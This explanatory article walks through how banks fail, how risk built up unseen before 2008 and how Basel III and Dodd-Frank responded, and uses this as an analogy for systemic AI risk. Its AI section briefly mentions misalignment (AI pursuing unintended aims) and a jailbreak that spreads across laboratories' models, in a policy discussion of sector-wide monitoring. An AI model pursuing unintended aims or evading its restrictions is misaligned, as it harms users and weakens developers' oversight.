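# Financial regulation after the 2008 crisis and what it suggests about hidden AI risk

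## What is systemic risk, and why compare AI with banking?

Systemic risk is the risk that trouble at one firm spreads until the whole system stops working. The term comes from finance. In 2008, losses on American home loans spread through banks and other financial firms in many countries until governments stepped in to stop the collapse. Those governments then wrote many new rules. Banks had to fund themselves with more of their owners' money, supervisors began testing how large banks would fare in hypothetical recessions, and new councils began monitoring the financial system as a whole. Legislators and regulators have since loosened some of these rules.

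Since about 2023, several economists, lawyers and AI researchers have argued that AI is now in roughly the position finance was in before 2008, and that its regulators could draw on the lessons of finance. To follow the argument, readers need to know a little about how banks work and fail.

### A small bank and how it fails

Suppose a bank has $100 million of assets, meaning everything it owns or is owed. Most of these assets are loans to households and businesses. The rest are cash and government bonds that the bank can turn into cash within a day.

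| What the bank owns | $ million | Where the money came from | $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 90 | Deposits | 94 |
| Cash and government bonds | 10 | Capital | 6 |
| Total | 100 | Total | 100 |

Deposits are a debt, because customers can take their money back at any time. Capital is the funding that belongs to the bank's owners and absorbs losses first. The bank never has to repay it, unlike deposits. The bank puts capital to work like the rest of its funding, and *Bank capital and liquidity*, a Bank of England primer (Farag, Harland and Nixon, 2013), warns against picturing it as a reserve in a vault, as the common phrase "holding capital" suggests. If borrowers default on $2 million of loans, the bank's assets fall from $100 million to $98 million. It still owes depositors $94 million, so its capital shrinks from $6 million to $4 million. If losses pass $6 million, the bank owes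 more than it owns and is insolvent.

Leverage is assets divided by capital, here $100 million divided by $6 million, or about 17. The higher a firm's leverage, the smaller the loss that makes it insolvent. Our bank can survive a fall of up to 6 percent in the value of its assets, but with $3 million of capital and leverage of 33, it could survive a fall of only 3 percent. Owners still have a reason to like high leverage, because the same profit is a larger return on less capital. A profit of $1 million is a 17 percent return on $6 million of capital and a 33 percent return on $3 million.

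Liquidity, by contrast, is the ability to pay what falls due without selling assets at a heavy loss. The bank has $10 million ready and owes $94 million that customers could ask for tomorrow, while its borrowers will repay over many years. Banks exist to take on this mismatch. The economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig showed in 1983 that a bank can give savers access to their money at short notice and give borrowers loans nobody can suddenly call in, as long as the savers do not all need their money at once. They also showed that this arrangement leaves a bank open to collapse on a mere rumour, as the Nobel Prize's *The laureates explained the central role of banks in financial crises* (2022) explains.

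The collapse takes the form of a run, in which many lenders or depositors withdraw at once because they expect others to do so. Suppose that every loan on our bank's books is sound, but a false rumour leads customers to ask for $34 million. The bank pays out its $10 million in cash and must quickly sell loans to raise the other $24 million. Buyers who know nothing about the borrowers offer 80 cents on the dollar, so the bank has to sell $30 million of loans, and the $6 million loss wipes out its capital. It now has $60 million in loans and $60 million in deposits. If more customers withdraw and it must sell more loans at that price, the run will have made a solvent bank insolvent, and the last people in the queue will not get all their money. So even a depositor who knows the rumour is false has good reason to join the queue if enough others believe it.

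One of the two standard government remedies for bank runs is deposit insurance, a state guarantee of customers' money. It removes the reason to run, so in theory the state never has to pay. But it does nothing for lenders outside the guarantee, and runs on lightly regulated firms that did bank-like business were central to the 2008 crisis.

The other remedy is a lender of last resort, a central bank that lends to solvent firms in a panic when nobody else will. In the example, the central bank would lend our bank $24 million and take some of its loans as security. The bank could then pay its customers without selling anything, avoiding the $6 million loss. Brooks (2024), in *Central Bank Liquidity Policy in Modern Times*, credits the most famous statement of the doctrine to the journalist Walter Bagehot, who wrote in 1873 and built on an 1802 book by Henry Thornton. Later writers summarized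 Bagehot's advice as lending freely, at a high interest rate, to solvent borrowers with good collateral. The high rate discourages banks that could borrow elsewhere, and the collateral protects the central bank. Bagehot also wanted the central bank to announce beforehand that it would lend, since people who expect a rescue have less reason to panic.

It is hard to tell which banks are solvent in a panic, because nobody is sure what their loans are worth. Brooks records a long disagreement about what central banks should do then. Some economists doubt that anyone can reliably tell a solvent bank from an insolvent one in a crisis, and would lend anyway to stop the panic from spreading. Others think that central banks can tell well enough, because they have access to supervisors' files, and should lend only to solvent banks.

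### When every bank is safe and the system is not

The failure of one small bank hurts its owners and perhaps some creditors, but a failure is systemic only if it does wider damage. The official definition comes from *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* (2009), a report to the G20 governments by the International Monetary Fund, the Bank for International Settlements (a bank for central banks) and the Financial Stability Board (a body that coordinates national regulators). The report defines systemic risk as the risk of a disruption to financial services that comes from damage to all or part of the financial system and could seriously harm the wider economy. Both conditions must hold, so a stock market fall that only makes people poorer does not qualify, however large it is. It becomes systemic if it weakens banks so much that they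 stop lending.

The 1930s are the standard example of systemic risk. The number of American banks halved in three years, and industrial production fell by 46 percent between January 1930 and March 1933. Ben Bernanke, who later led the US central bank through the 2008 crisis, showed in 1983 that the bank failures explained much of the depth and length of the slump. When a bank closes, its knowledge of its borrowers is lost, and other lenders need years to rebuild it.

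Supervisors can look at the soundness of single firms, which is called microprudential oversight, or at risks that arise from how firms are connected or act alike, which is called macroprudential oversight. *A Macroprudential Approach to Financial Regulation* (Hanson, Kashyap and Stein, 2011) shows the difference with a bank much like ours. Suppose the bank's assets lose no more than 6 percent of their value in 199 quarters out of 200. Capital equal to 6 percent of assets then limits the chance of failure in any one quarter to 0.5 percent, and a supervisor can fairly call the bank safe.

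If ten such banks lend to unrelated borrowers, the chance that all ten fail in the same quarter is 0.005 to the tenth power, which is effectively zero. If they all hold the same kind of mortgage, the chance is 0.5 percent, or about once in fifty years, because whatever ruins one ruins the rest. Ten inspectors who each examined one bank would write the same reports in both cases.

The banks' response to a loss can then make things worse. If each bank loses $2 million, its capital falls to $4 million. To get back to a ratio of 6 percent, a bank can either raise $2 million from investors or cut its assets from $98 million to about $67 million. A microprudential supervisor has no reason to prefer one over the other. When one bank shrinks, its competitors take over the business, but when ten try to shed $31 million each, they are all selling the same loans, and the most natural buyers, other banks,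 are selling too. Economists call this a fire sale. If it lowers the price of those loans by 5 percent, each bank that has yet to sell loses another $4.4 million on its remaining $88 million of loans, which is more than its remaining capital. All ten banks are now insolvent, even though each was doing what its supervisor wanted.

Fire sales also hurt ordinary businesses by making it more expensive for them to borrow. As Hanson and colleagues point out, an investor who can earn 20 percent by buying distressed securities has no reason to make a new loan for less. They also explain why banks do not prevent this themselves by raising more capital in good times. Short-term debt is cheap, and a bank that takes on more of it keeps the benefit, while other banks bear part of the cost because their assets lose value if that bank has to sell quickly.

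The distinction predates the crisis. Borio (2003), in *Towards a macroprudential framework for financial supervision and regulation?*, compared the financial system to a portfolio of securities. A microprudential supervisor worries about heavy losses on each security separately, while a macroprudential supervisor worries about heavy losses on the whole portfolio. Only the macroprudential supervisor therefore needs to know which securities fall together. On the microprudential view, a system is sound if and only if each firm in it is sound. In Borio's account, the macroprudential view rejects both parts of this claim, because some firms can fail without much harm to the economy and, as with the ten banks, firms that look sound individually can still fail together. More fundamentally, microprudential analysis treats risk as coming from outside the banks, while the macroprudential view is that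 banks partly create it by reacting to one another.

### The comparison as an argument

Discussions of AI and systemic risk mix two worries. The first is about AI in finance. If many banks rely on the same few models, they may all sell at the same moment. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (2026), a policy note from the European research network SUERF, covers this worry. The second is about AI itself as the system in which trouble could build up and spread. Here frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable models, are roughly in the place of the banks. The comparison with the years before 2008 is mainly about the second worry, though several people who draw it move back and forth between the two.

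The trouble in question could be misalignment, where an AI system pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. It could also be correlated failure, where many systems fail at once because they share a component, a model or a weakness. Put in order, the argument has four premises:

1. Before 2008, risk built up in the financial system and no authority saw the whole of it.
2. Rules against that kind of risk came only after the system had failed.
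3. Risk from AI might build up in the same way, across many developers and users, where nobody who examines one model or one company at a time would notice it.
4. Monitoring of the whole sector might reveal the build-up in time.

The conclusion is that governments should set up such monitoring now, before anything has failed.

Historians can check the claims about finance. For example, Danielsson and Uthemann (2023) write in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* that nobody had an overview of the total market for structured credit during the 2008 crisis, because the data sat with separate firms and authorities. Structured credit here means bundles of loans that banks cut into slices and sold.

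Mehta (2026) draws an explicit analogy between AI and banking in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*. Today's safety tests and company policies mostly judge individual models and releases, much as microprudential supervision judges individual banks. Mehta gives the example of a jailbreak, a way of getting a model past its restrictions. A jailbreak that works against one laboratory's system may work against similar systems elsewhere before any company's own review has caught up.

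Monitoring has to detect risks, and its warnings are of little use unless they reach somebody who has the power to act and does so. Mehta treats these as separate gaps and proposes sector-wide monitoring with responses agreed in advance. A reader might accept the history of 2008 but doubt that AI resembles banking, or accept the resemblance but doubt that anyone knows what to measure. Even if the analogy fails, there could be other reasons to monitor AI developers.

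### Acting early, or acting on evidence

People compare AI with banking for different purposes. Paech (2026), who teaches financial law at the London School of Economics, uses the comparison in *Governing the Digital Economy Demands a Post-Financial-Crisis Scale of Commitment* to argue that regulators should have the authority to act on forecasts of risk before any harm occurs. Paech also wants reporting duties in place well beforehand, because regulators cannot act on risks they don't know about.

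*Technoprudentialism* (2023), from the political-risk consultancy Eurasia Group, proposes international AI bodies modelled on those that oversee global finance. These bodies would find risks before they do damage, without stifling growth. Part of the appeal is diplomatic. GZERO Media's *Can the world learn how to govern artificial intelligence* notes that the United States, China and Europe cooperate in the financial bodies despite their conflicts.

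Mendonca and Baily (2026), in *Lenny Mendonca & Martin Neil Baily see looming worker displacement*, write that the AI industry's concentration and interconnections resemble those from before the 2008 crisis. But they think the post-crisis rules already offer a roadmap, the systemic financial risk from AI is manageable if regulators act urgently, and lost jobs are the bigger problem.

Others conclude from finance that rules have to change as knowledge does. INSEAD Knowledge's *Managing Systemic Risks in Tech* (2023) argues that imperfect rules which improve over time are much better than none, and that rules made in anticipation of problems can coexist with rules made in response to them. Paech partly shares this view and endorses the OECD's call to replace "regulate-and-forget" with "adapt-and-learn".

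The more exact version of this idea is evidence-triggered regulation, in which rules tighten when agreed evidence of danger appears rather than beforehand. Its best-known form is the if-then commitment, which Holden Karnofsky set out in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-then commitments for AI risk reduction* (2024). A company or regulator names a "tripwire" capability and writes down what must follow if a model has it. Karnofsky's main example is a model that could coach a malicious amateur through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon. If tests find that ability, the developer must guard the model's files against theft and may release the model only in a form that prevents even a determined user from getting such help. A developer that cannot yet meet these conditions has to hold the model back, which probably means pausing development once the warning signs appear. For models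 without the ability, the only requirement is the testing.

Karnofsky presents this as a compromise. People who expect the dangerous ability soon can also expect the safeguards soon, while people who think it is decades away or impossible are agreeing to little more than some testing.

Much then depends on what counts as evidence. The newsletter Transformer described a 2024 proposal by a group of prominent researchers for a blueprint that would match possible developments, including model capabilities and demonstrated harms, to policy responses in advance. A rule that only demonstrated harm can trigger would come after the damage, as the banking rules did, but one that a test result can trigger may come before it if the test is good enough. Because tests can miss things, Karnofsky's Carnegie paper suggests applying the safeguards once a model seems to be getting close to the tripwire.

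## How did risk build up unseen before 2008?

Banks regularly reported their assets and capital before 2008, but a large part of the lending business had moved to what economists call shadow banks, which those figures covered badly or not at all. Shadow banks fund long-term loans with short-term debt, as ordinary banks do, but outside the rules for banks and without deposit insurance or a regular right to borrow from the central bank. According to the 2011 report of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the panel that Congress created to find the causes of the crisis, this system had grown to rival traditional banking in size, and regulators went on rating many firms as safe and sound until just before they collapsed.

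### Mortgages become securities

A bank that keeps the mortgages it makes bears the loss if borrowers default. In securitization, the bank instead pools thousands of mortgages and sells them to a separate legal entity, which pays for them by selling bonds. The bondholders then receive the borrowers' payments. *Securitized banking and the run on repo* (Gorton and Metrick, 2012) puts the share of subprime mortgages financed this way at about 80 percent in 2005 and 2006. Subprime mortgages went to people with patchy credit histories, no proof of income or no down payment.

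The bonds from one pool carry very different risks. Suppose a pool holds $100 million of mortgages. The bottom layer of bonds, $5 million, absorbs the first losses. A middle layer of $15 million absorbs the next ones, and the top $80 million loses nothing until losses on the pool pass 20 percent. Rating agencies gave top layers their best grade, AAA. Banks then combined middle layers from many pools into a new pool and sliced it the same way. The resulting bonds, called collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), mostly got high ratings too.

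Those ratings made sense as long as the pools failed separately, so that payments from Ohio could make up for defaults in Florida. But if house prices fall everywhere and every pool loses 20 percent, every middle layer is worth nothing, and so is a CDO built from middle layers, including the part rated AAA. Brunnermeier (2009) points out in *Deciphering the Liquidity and Credit Crunch 2007–2008* that the United States had not seen a nationwide fall in house prices since the Second World War. The agencies' models assumed that regional markets would move fairly independently, but the commission found that borrowers defaulted in large numbers across the country. The design of the loans made this likely. Gorton and Metrick explain that a typical subprime mortgage had a fixed interest rate for two or three years and a much higher one afterwards, which more or less forced the borrower to refinance.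 Refinancing was easy only while the house was gaining value, so borrowers in every state depended on rising prices.

When a bank sold a mortgage, the risk disappeared from its accounts. But much of that risk returned to banks, because they were among the most active buyers of the new securities. Under Basel II, the international capital rules that took effect in Europe in 2007, a bank needed almost no capital against a bond rated AAA.

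### Vehicles off the balance sheet

Banks also set up separate companies to hold loans and securities. These companies bought long-term assets with money raised by selling short-term debt, called asset-backed commercial paper, which fell due after 90 days on average. Each company therefore had to find new lenders several times a year, and the bank that set it up promised to support it if it couldn't.

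Brunnermeier shows how banks could hold less capital against much the same risk by moving loans to a vehicle. Under the older rules, Basel I, a bank needed capital of 8 percent of its loans, or $80 million for $1 billion of loans. It needed much less if it moved the loans to a vehicle and signed a contract to lend to that vehicle in an emergency. It needed none if it signed no contract and everyone simply understood that it would help the vehicle to protect its own reputation.

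Just before the crisis there were 36 structured investment vehicles, one type of these companies, with almost $400 billion in assets, three times as much as in 2004, according to commission figures quoted by Crane Data, a firm that follows money market funds. Citigroup sponsored seven of them. Shvartsman's *Citigroup Gave Its SIVs $7.6 Bln* reported at the time that the bank had lent them $7.6 billion by the end of October 2007 because other lenders had withdrawn. Citigroup's official leverage at the end of that year was 32 to 1, but it would have been 48 to 1 with the debts it had moved off its balance sheet, according to commission figures in Slate's *Hock Around the Clock*.

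### Borrowing overnight

Investment banks, such as Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, took no ordinary deposits. They relied heavily on repurchase agreements, or repo, which are loans secured on securities. In Gorton and Metrick's example, a bank sells a bond worth $100 for $80 and agrees to buy it back later for $88. The lender earns 10 percent, and keeps the bond if the bank defaults. The $20 gap between the bond's value and the loan is called the haircut, here 20 percent, and it protects the lender if the bond's price falls.

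Companies and funds with hundreds of millions in cash liked repo because deposit insurance covers only limited sums, and collateral was the next best protection. The loans often lasted a single night. According to Brunnermeier, the share of investment banks' assets financed by overnight repo roughly doubled between 2000 and 2007. At the end of 2007, Bear Stearns had $11.8 billion of capital and $383.6 billion of debts, and was borrowing $50 billion to $70 billion of that debt anew each night.

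Nobody knew how large the repo market was. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, collected figures only from the 19 dealers it traded with directly, which reported $4.5 trillion in March 2008. Gorton and Metrick compared several indirect estimates and arrived at about $10 trillion, roughly equal to the total assets of all US banks, but they stress that the exact size is unknown.

Even the figures that firms published could understate their risk. Investors and rating agencies watched leverage at the end of each quarter, and the commission found that Bear Stearns sold assets just before those dates to lower its reported leverage.

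### AIG's swaps

A credit default swap works like insurance on a bond. The buyer pays a regular fee, and the seller covers the loss if the bond defaults. *AIG in Hindsight* (McDonald and Paulson, 2015) reports that the insurance group AIG had sold swaps on $527 billion of debt by the end of 2007. An insurer normally has to set money aside for future claims, but the law did not treat swaps as insurance. The commission concluded that AIG would have had to keep adequate reserves if the law had done so (Insurance Journal, 2011).

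AIG described $379 billion of these swaps as a way for the buyers, mainly European banks, to reduce the capital they had to hold. A bank with AIG's guarantee looked safer to its supervisor. Accounting conventions kept the swaps from showing up directly on AIG's balance sheet, so the risk left the banks' books without clearly appearing on AIG's. AIG's annual report used the abbreviation "CDO" twice for 2006 and 93 times for 2007.

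The swaps AIG sold to reduce the capital banks had to hold had a paper loss of only about 0.1 percent in 2008. AIG's big losses came from $78 billion of swaps on CDOs. Many of these contracts required AIG to post cash collateral if the insured bonds lost enough value, and to post more if the rating agencies cut AIG's own credit rating. AIG could therefore run out of cash before any of the insured bonds defaulted.

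### How a small fall in prices spreads

A firm with $30 billion of securities, funded by $1 billion of capital and $29 billion of overnight repo, has a leverage of 30. A price fall of 3.3 percent would wipe out its capital, but it would have to start selling long before that. The table shows what happens if the firm tries to keep its leverage at 30 while prices fall by 1 percent three times, at first because of bad news and then because it and similar firms are selling.

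| $ billion | Securities | Capital | Leverage | Must sell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30.0 | 1.00 | 30 | 0 |
| First fall of 1 percent | 29.7 | 0.70 | 42 | 8.7 |
| Second fall, after those sales | 20.8 | 0.49 | 42 | 6.1 |
| Third fall, after further sales | 14.6 | 0.34 | 42 | 4.3 |

Brunnermeier calls this a loss spiral. It is a fire sale like the one by the ten banks in the earlier example, and selling again makes sense for each firm. If this firm had kept all its securities through the same three price falls, it would have had only $0.11 billion of capital left.

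Rising haircuts force the firm to sell even more. With $1 billion of capital, it can finance $30 billion of securities only if lenders accept a haircut of about 3.3 percent. If they ask for 5 percent after the first price fall, the remaining $0.7 billion of capital supports only $14 billion of securities, and the firm has to sell $15.7 billion instead of $8.7 billion.

Brunnermeier gives several reasons why lenders tighten their terms when prices fall, even though bargains are plentiful. A sudden fall may mean more turbulence is coming, and lenders who estimate risk from recent prices will raise their estimates. Lenders also begin to suspect that borrowers are pledging their worst bonds and keeping the good ones.

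The arithmetic shows how sales can set off such spirals, but it is less certain how often this happens in practice. The GAO, the US Congress's audit office, interviewed regulators and market participants for a 2009 report. Some said forced sales had driven prices down in this way, and others said they had generally not seen it.

### From bad mortgages to a panic

The first losses were visible. An index called the ABX, launched in January 2006, gave the public a price for the risk in subprime securities. In Gorton and Metrick's data, the extra yearly interest that investors wanted on its riskier bonds rose from 1.5 percentage points at the start of 2007 to 5.5 by March and 17.4 by the end of July. Most other markets stayed calm until late July, and banks charged each other only about 0.08 percentage points extra on three-month loans for the risk that the borrower might fail.

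In July 2007 an investment vehicle belonging to IKB, a small German bank, could not renew its commercial paper, and IKB could not provide the credit it had promised. On August 9 the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds because it could not value their securities. That day the extra interest banks charged to lend to each other jumped to 0.4 percentage points, and the European Central Bank lent banks €95 billion overnight. By October 2008 the extra interest had reached 3.6 points.

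Gorton and Metrick studied why a problem in subprime lending had hurt markets unrelated to housing. They tracked prices for hundreds of securities, including AAA bonds backed by car loans, student loans and credit card debt. These bonds moved with what banks charged to lend to each other, not with the subprime index. Investors had begun to worry about the banks that used such bonds as collateral, and about the price the bonds would fetch if a bank failed. One average of repo haircuts, the share of the collateral's value that lenders won't lend against, rose from zero in early 2007 to nearly 50 percent in late 2008. Gorton and Metrick compare this to a bank run, because a higher haircut takes funding away from a bank just as a withdrawal does. In a $10 trillion market, an average haircut of 20 percent would leave banks $2 trillion short.

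ICMA, a trade association for the bond and repo markets, objects that the model behind this account has fundamental calibration flaws. The average haircut does need careful reading, because it gives nine kinds of collateral equal weight and nobody has data on how much of each kind banks used. In 2008 the mean haircut was 68 percent for subprime and other securities without a market price, but under 1 percent for good corporate bonds. The figures are strong evidence that lenders refused certain collateral, but they only weakly indicate how much money lenders withdrew overall.

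Bear Stearns lost its repo funding in March 2008. On Thursday, March 13, it told the Federal Reserve Bank of New York that it expected many lenders not to renew their loans the next day, and that without help it would have to file for bankruptcy on Friday morning. Yale Program on Financial Stability's *Ad-Hoc Emergency Liquidity* describes the $12.9 billion loan that kept it running until the weekend, when JPMorgan Chase agreed to buy it. The commission found that regulators then knew the other investment banks had the same weaknesses. Lehman Brothers went bankrupt six months later, on September 15.

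On the same day, the rating agencies downgraded AIG. Demands for collateral on its CDO swaps rose from $23.4 billion the previous Friday to $32 billion, and AIG was $12.4 billion short. The Federal Reserve lent it $85 billion on September 16. Robert Lewis, AIG's chief risk officer, later argued that the firm had only run short of cash. He testified to the commission that the bonds had not caused AIG actual credit losses and that their values would have been expected to recover (Lewis 2010). McDonald and Paulson found that some of the bonds had suffered permanent losses by October 2014, and concluded that AIG had a solvency problem as well.

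They also think the swaps get too much attention. AIG had lent out bonds belonging to its life insurance companies for cash and put much of it into mortgage securities. When the borrowers returned the bonds and wanted their money back, AIG lost about $21 billion. Without the rescue, eight of its eleven largest life insurers would have ended 2008 with negative capital. This gives some support to Peter Wallison, a member of the commission who dissented from its report. PropertyCasualty360 (2011) reported that Wallison denied the inquiry had found evidence that default swaps were a significant cause of the crisis, and that he mainly blamed decades of government policy to expand home ownership.

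### Hidden from whom?

Risk was hidden before 2008 in three ways: some had not been measured by anyone, some was known to firms but not to the authorities, and some was in plain view but people did not believe it. Each problem calls for a different remedy.

The size of the repo market is the clearest case of something nobody measured, but nobody measured the web of contracts between firms either. Brunnermeier imagines four firms in a circle, where each owes the next the same amount. Their debts would cancel out if anyone could see the whole circle, but each firm sees only its own contracts, so it worries about its neighbour and buys protection. Something similar happened in the week after Lehman failed, when the big investment banks all bought default swaps against each other and the price of that protection almost doubled. A month before the failure, the New York Fed was still trying to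 find out what exposures Lehman's derivatives contracts had created. No single firm could have supplied the full answer, so an authority would have had to collect and combine the contracts from all of them.

Examples of risks that firms understood and kept from the authorities are harder to find. Bear Stearns knew what it was doing at the end of each quarter, and AIG did not publicly disclose its swaps on CDOs until August 2007. But senior executives often knew very little about the risks their firms were taking. The commission found that AIG's senior managers did not know the terms of their own swaps, and that Merrill Lynch's top managers were surprised by how many supposedly super-safe mortgage securities the firm still held. Citigroup's chief executive testified that a huge position in highly rated mortgage securities would not have attracted his attention. A supervisor who relied on executives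 would therefore have learned little, and reporting rules would have helped only if they had collected information from the trading desks.

However, house prices, household debt and the spread of loans without proof of income were all public knowledge. Supervisors recognized early on that CDOs and default swaps could concentrate risk instead of spreading it, but the commission judged their response weak. In the summer of 2007, the heads of the Federal Reserve and the Treasury were still assuring the public that the subprime trouble would be contained.

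Some economists had given explicit warnings. In 2003 Claudio Borio and William White of the Bank for International Settlements presented a paper at the annual central bankers' conference in Jackson Hole, Wyoming. In an ordinary boom, rising consumer prices lead the central bank to raise interest rates, which also slows borrowing. Borio and White argued that this might not happen now that inflation was low and stable, and that debt and asset prices could grow to dangerous levels without inflation rising. They wanted central banks to be ready to raise rates in such a boom even when inflation was under control. The prevailing view at the Federal Reserve was that nobody could reliably identify a bubble, and that it was better to deal with the damage after one had burst.

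Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, presented *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?* at the same conference in 2005. He argued that investment managers whose pay depends on beating their rivals gain from taking risks that earn a little extra almost every year but very occasionally cause a disaster, because the extra income looks like skill. They also gain from holding what everyone else holds, since few people lose their jobs over a mistake the whole industry made. Rajan warned that if banks suffered losses and nobody knew which banks had them, lending between banks could freeze and a full-blown crisis could follow. This is close to what happened in August 2007. Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, called the paper's premise largely misguided.

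The people who were not persuaded are easy to judge too harshly. The warnings came without a date, and acting on them meant slowing a growing economy on the basis of an argument. We also remember these warnings because they came true. According to Brunnermeier, many investors suspected a credit bubble by early 2007 but thought they would earn more by staying invested than by betting against it. Better data would not have changed that calculation.

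The commission's majority put much of the blame on regulators, who it said had ample power and chose not to use it. Hennessey (2011) replies in *Dissenting Statement* that large firms also failed in Iceland, Spain, Germany and the United Kingdom, often under stricter rules than American ones. That is a good reason to doubt that lax American supervision explains the crisis by itself. It does not excuse the American regulators, because supervisors in several countries can miss the same risk.

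### Why calm encourages borrowing

The economist Hyman Minsky had argued for decades that calm periods lead to crises. He grouped borrowers by how they expect to repay. Cautious borrowers can cover interest and principal from their income. Others can pay the interest but need a new loan when the old one falls due, and the most fragile cannot pay the interest unless the asset they bought rises in price. After a crisis, lenders insist on cautious borrowers. As years pass with few defaults, they start to see that caution as lost profit and accept the other kinds too. Many subprime mortgages were close to the most fragile kind, because the borrower planned to refinance once the house rose in value.

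Formal risk management can also let risk build up unseen. Suppose a bank keeps enough capital to survive the worst quarterly loss in its recent data. If that loss is 6 percent of assets, its leverage is about 17. After some quiet years the worst loss in the data is only 3 percent, so the bank can double its assets on the same capital without breaking its rule, and its leverage rises to about 33. A 4 percent loss, which the bank would once have survived, would now make it insolvent.

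Markus Brunnermeier and Yuliy Sannikov named this the volatility paradox and modeled it mathematically in *A Macroeconomic Model with a Financial Sector* (2014). In their model of the economy, financial firms choose to borrow more when outside shocks are small. Their higher leverage then amplifies the shocks that do arrive, through forced sales like those in the table above. The danger of violent price swings remains even when outside shocks shrink almost to nothing, because the firms' own borrowing creates it.

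The paradox helps explain why the standard measures were so reassuring. In the first half of 2007, just before the panic, repo lenders asked for no haircut on any of the kinds of collateral that Gorton and Metrick tracked, including subprime securities. Danielsson, in *Here's how to avoid systemic economic crises in future*, argues that banks' risk models also regularly show too little risk before a crisis and too much after it. The models are based mostly on data from ordinary days. A typical rich country has a systemic crisis about once every 43 years, so the data contain very few crises.

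## What did Dodd-Frank and Basel III change?

Governments responded to the crisis with two large sets of rules. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors that meets in Basel, Switzerland, wrote Basel III, an international agreement on how banks must fund themselves. It is binding in a country only after that country puts it into law. The Dodd-Frank Act, an 848-page American law, also covers mortgage lenders, rating agencies, the failure of large financial firms, and derivatives (contracts, such as default swaps, whose value depends on something else).

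Most of the main rules answer a particular weakness of 2007 and 2008:

| Weakness before the crisis | Rule that answers it |
|---|---|
| Banks had little capital, and some of it could not absorb losses | Higher minimum for common equity |
| Banks went on paying dividends as losses mounted | Conservation buffer |
| The failure of a very large bank did the most damage | Surcharge for globally important banks |
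| Banks needed almost no capital for assets that looked safe | Leverage ratio and output floor |
| Firms depended on loans that lenders could withdraw overnight | Liquidity coverage ratio |
| Nobody could see who owed what on swaps | Central clearing and reporting of derivatives |
| The only way to close a huge firm was ordinary bankruptcy | Living wills and resolution powers |
| No authority had data on the whole system | Office of Financial Research |

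Dodd-Frank also required large banks to undergo stress tests, which estimate a bank's losses in an imagined recession. It created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a body of regulators that watches for systemic risk.

### How much capital a bank needs

Basel III measures capital mainly against risk-weighted assets. Each asset counts in proportion to how risky regulators think it is:

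common equity ratio = common equity ÷ risk-weighted assets

Common equity is capital in the strict sense, meaning the money shareholders have put in and the profits the bank has kept. The Basel Committee's *Risk-based capital requirements* (2026) sets the minimum at 4.5 percent. Under Basel II it was 2 percent, and banks could count items worth little in a crisis, such as future tax savings that only a profitable bank can use. In *Strengthened capital framework*, the Bank for International Settlements estimates that the old 2 percent equals about 1 percent under the new definition.

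A hypothetical bank has $1,000 billion of assets and has promised businesses $250 billion of credit that they have not yet drawn. The rules treat 40 percent of that promised credit as already lent, which makes it harder to move risk off the balance sheet with a promise of emergency credit. For brevity, this example ignores the extra amounts that banks must add for trading losses and for mishaps such as fraud.

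| | Amount, $ billion | Risk weight | Risk-weighted, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash and government bonds | 300 | 0% | 0 |
| Mortgages | 400 | 30% | 120 |
| Loans to businesses | 300 | 100% | 300 |
| Promised credit, counted at 40% | 100 | 100% | 100 |
| Total | 1,100 | | 520 |

The bank has $47 billion of common equity, so its ratio is 9.0 percent. Every bank needs a conservation buffer of 2.5 percent on top of the 4.5 percent minimum. A globally important bank also needs a surcharge, which depends on a score for its size, its complexity, its links to other firms, its business abroad and how hard it would be to replace. The surcharge starts at 1 percent and rises to 3.5 percent for the highest scores. The Basel Committee initially left the top class empty as a deterrent, and will add another class with a 4.5 percent surcharge if any bank reaches the 3.5 percent class. If the bank's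 surcharge is 1.5 percent, it needs a total of 8.5 percent, or $44.2 billion.

A bank whose ratio is between 4.5 and 8.5 percent can keep lending as before but must retain part of its profits. If our bank loses $5 billion, its ratio falls to 8.1 percent and it must retain at least 40 percent of its profits. The required share rises as the ratio falls, and below 5.5 percent the bank may not pay dividends or discretionary bonuses or buy back its shares. The committee explicitly rejects the argument that a weakened bank must keep paying dividends to look strong, because if one weakened bank does this, others may feel they have to do the same. Regulators can raise the buffer further when credit is growing fast.

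### How to game a risk weight

Banks can game risk weights to improve their capital ratios without adding capital or taking less risk. One way is to buy assets whose official weight is too low for their risk. AAA-rated slices of mortgage pools were an example before 2008. Greek government bonds were another, with a weight of zero at European banks until a 2012 restructuring cost private holders more than half of the bonds' face value.

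Another way is for a bank to use its own models. With a supervisor's approval, a large bank may estimate how likely its borrowers are to default, and a lower estimate means a lower risk weight. The bank can reach a low estimate without cheating, because defaults are rare in good years and many models fit the data. It has a reason to prefer the ones that show less risk.

Suppose our bank's models cut the risk weight on business lending from 100 to 60 percent and on mortgages from 30 to 15 percent. The loans are the same, but risk-weighted assets fall from $520 billion to $300 billion, and the common equity the bank needs falls from $44.2 billion to $25.5 billion. The bank could pay $21.5 billion to its shareholders and still comply.

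The output floor limits this. A bank that uses models must also calculate its risk-weighted assets with the standard weights, and once the rule is fully in force it may not report less than 72.5 percent of that result. For our bank the floor is $377 billion, so it needs at least $32 billion of common equity, whatever its models produce. In the committee's worked example, a bank's models produce a figure of 76 and the standard method gives 140, so the floor raises the bank's figure to 101.5. According to a BIS summary of the reforms, the limits on models are meant to reduce unwarranted variability between banks.

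The leverage ratio ignores risk weights altogether:

leverage ratio = Tier 1 capital ÷ total exposure

Tier 1 capital is common equity plus certain bonds that absorb losses before other debts do. Total exposure includes promised credit and other items off the balance sheet. The ratio is roughly the inverse of leverage, so a higher figure means a safer bank. If our bank has $8 billion of such bonds, its ratio is $55 billion divided by $1,100 billion, or 5 percent. The minimum is 3 percent plus half the surcharge for a globally important bank, which comes to 3.75 percent here. Our bank needs at least $41.3 billion of Tier 1 capital. With $8 billion of it in bonds, at least $33.3 billion has to be common equity. The bank's models still save it money, but less than they would without the two backstops.

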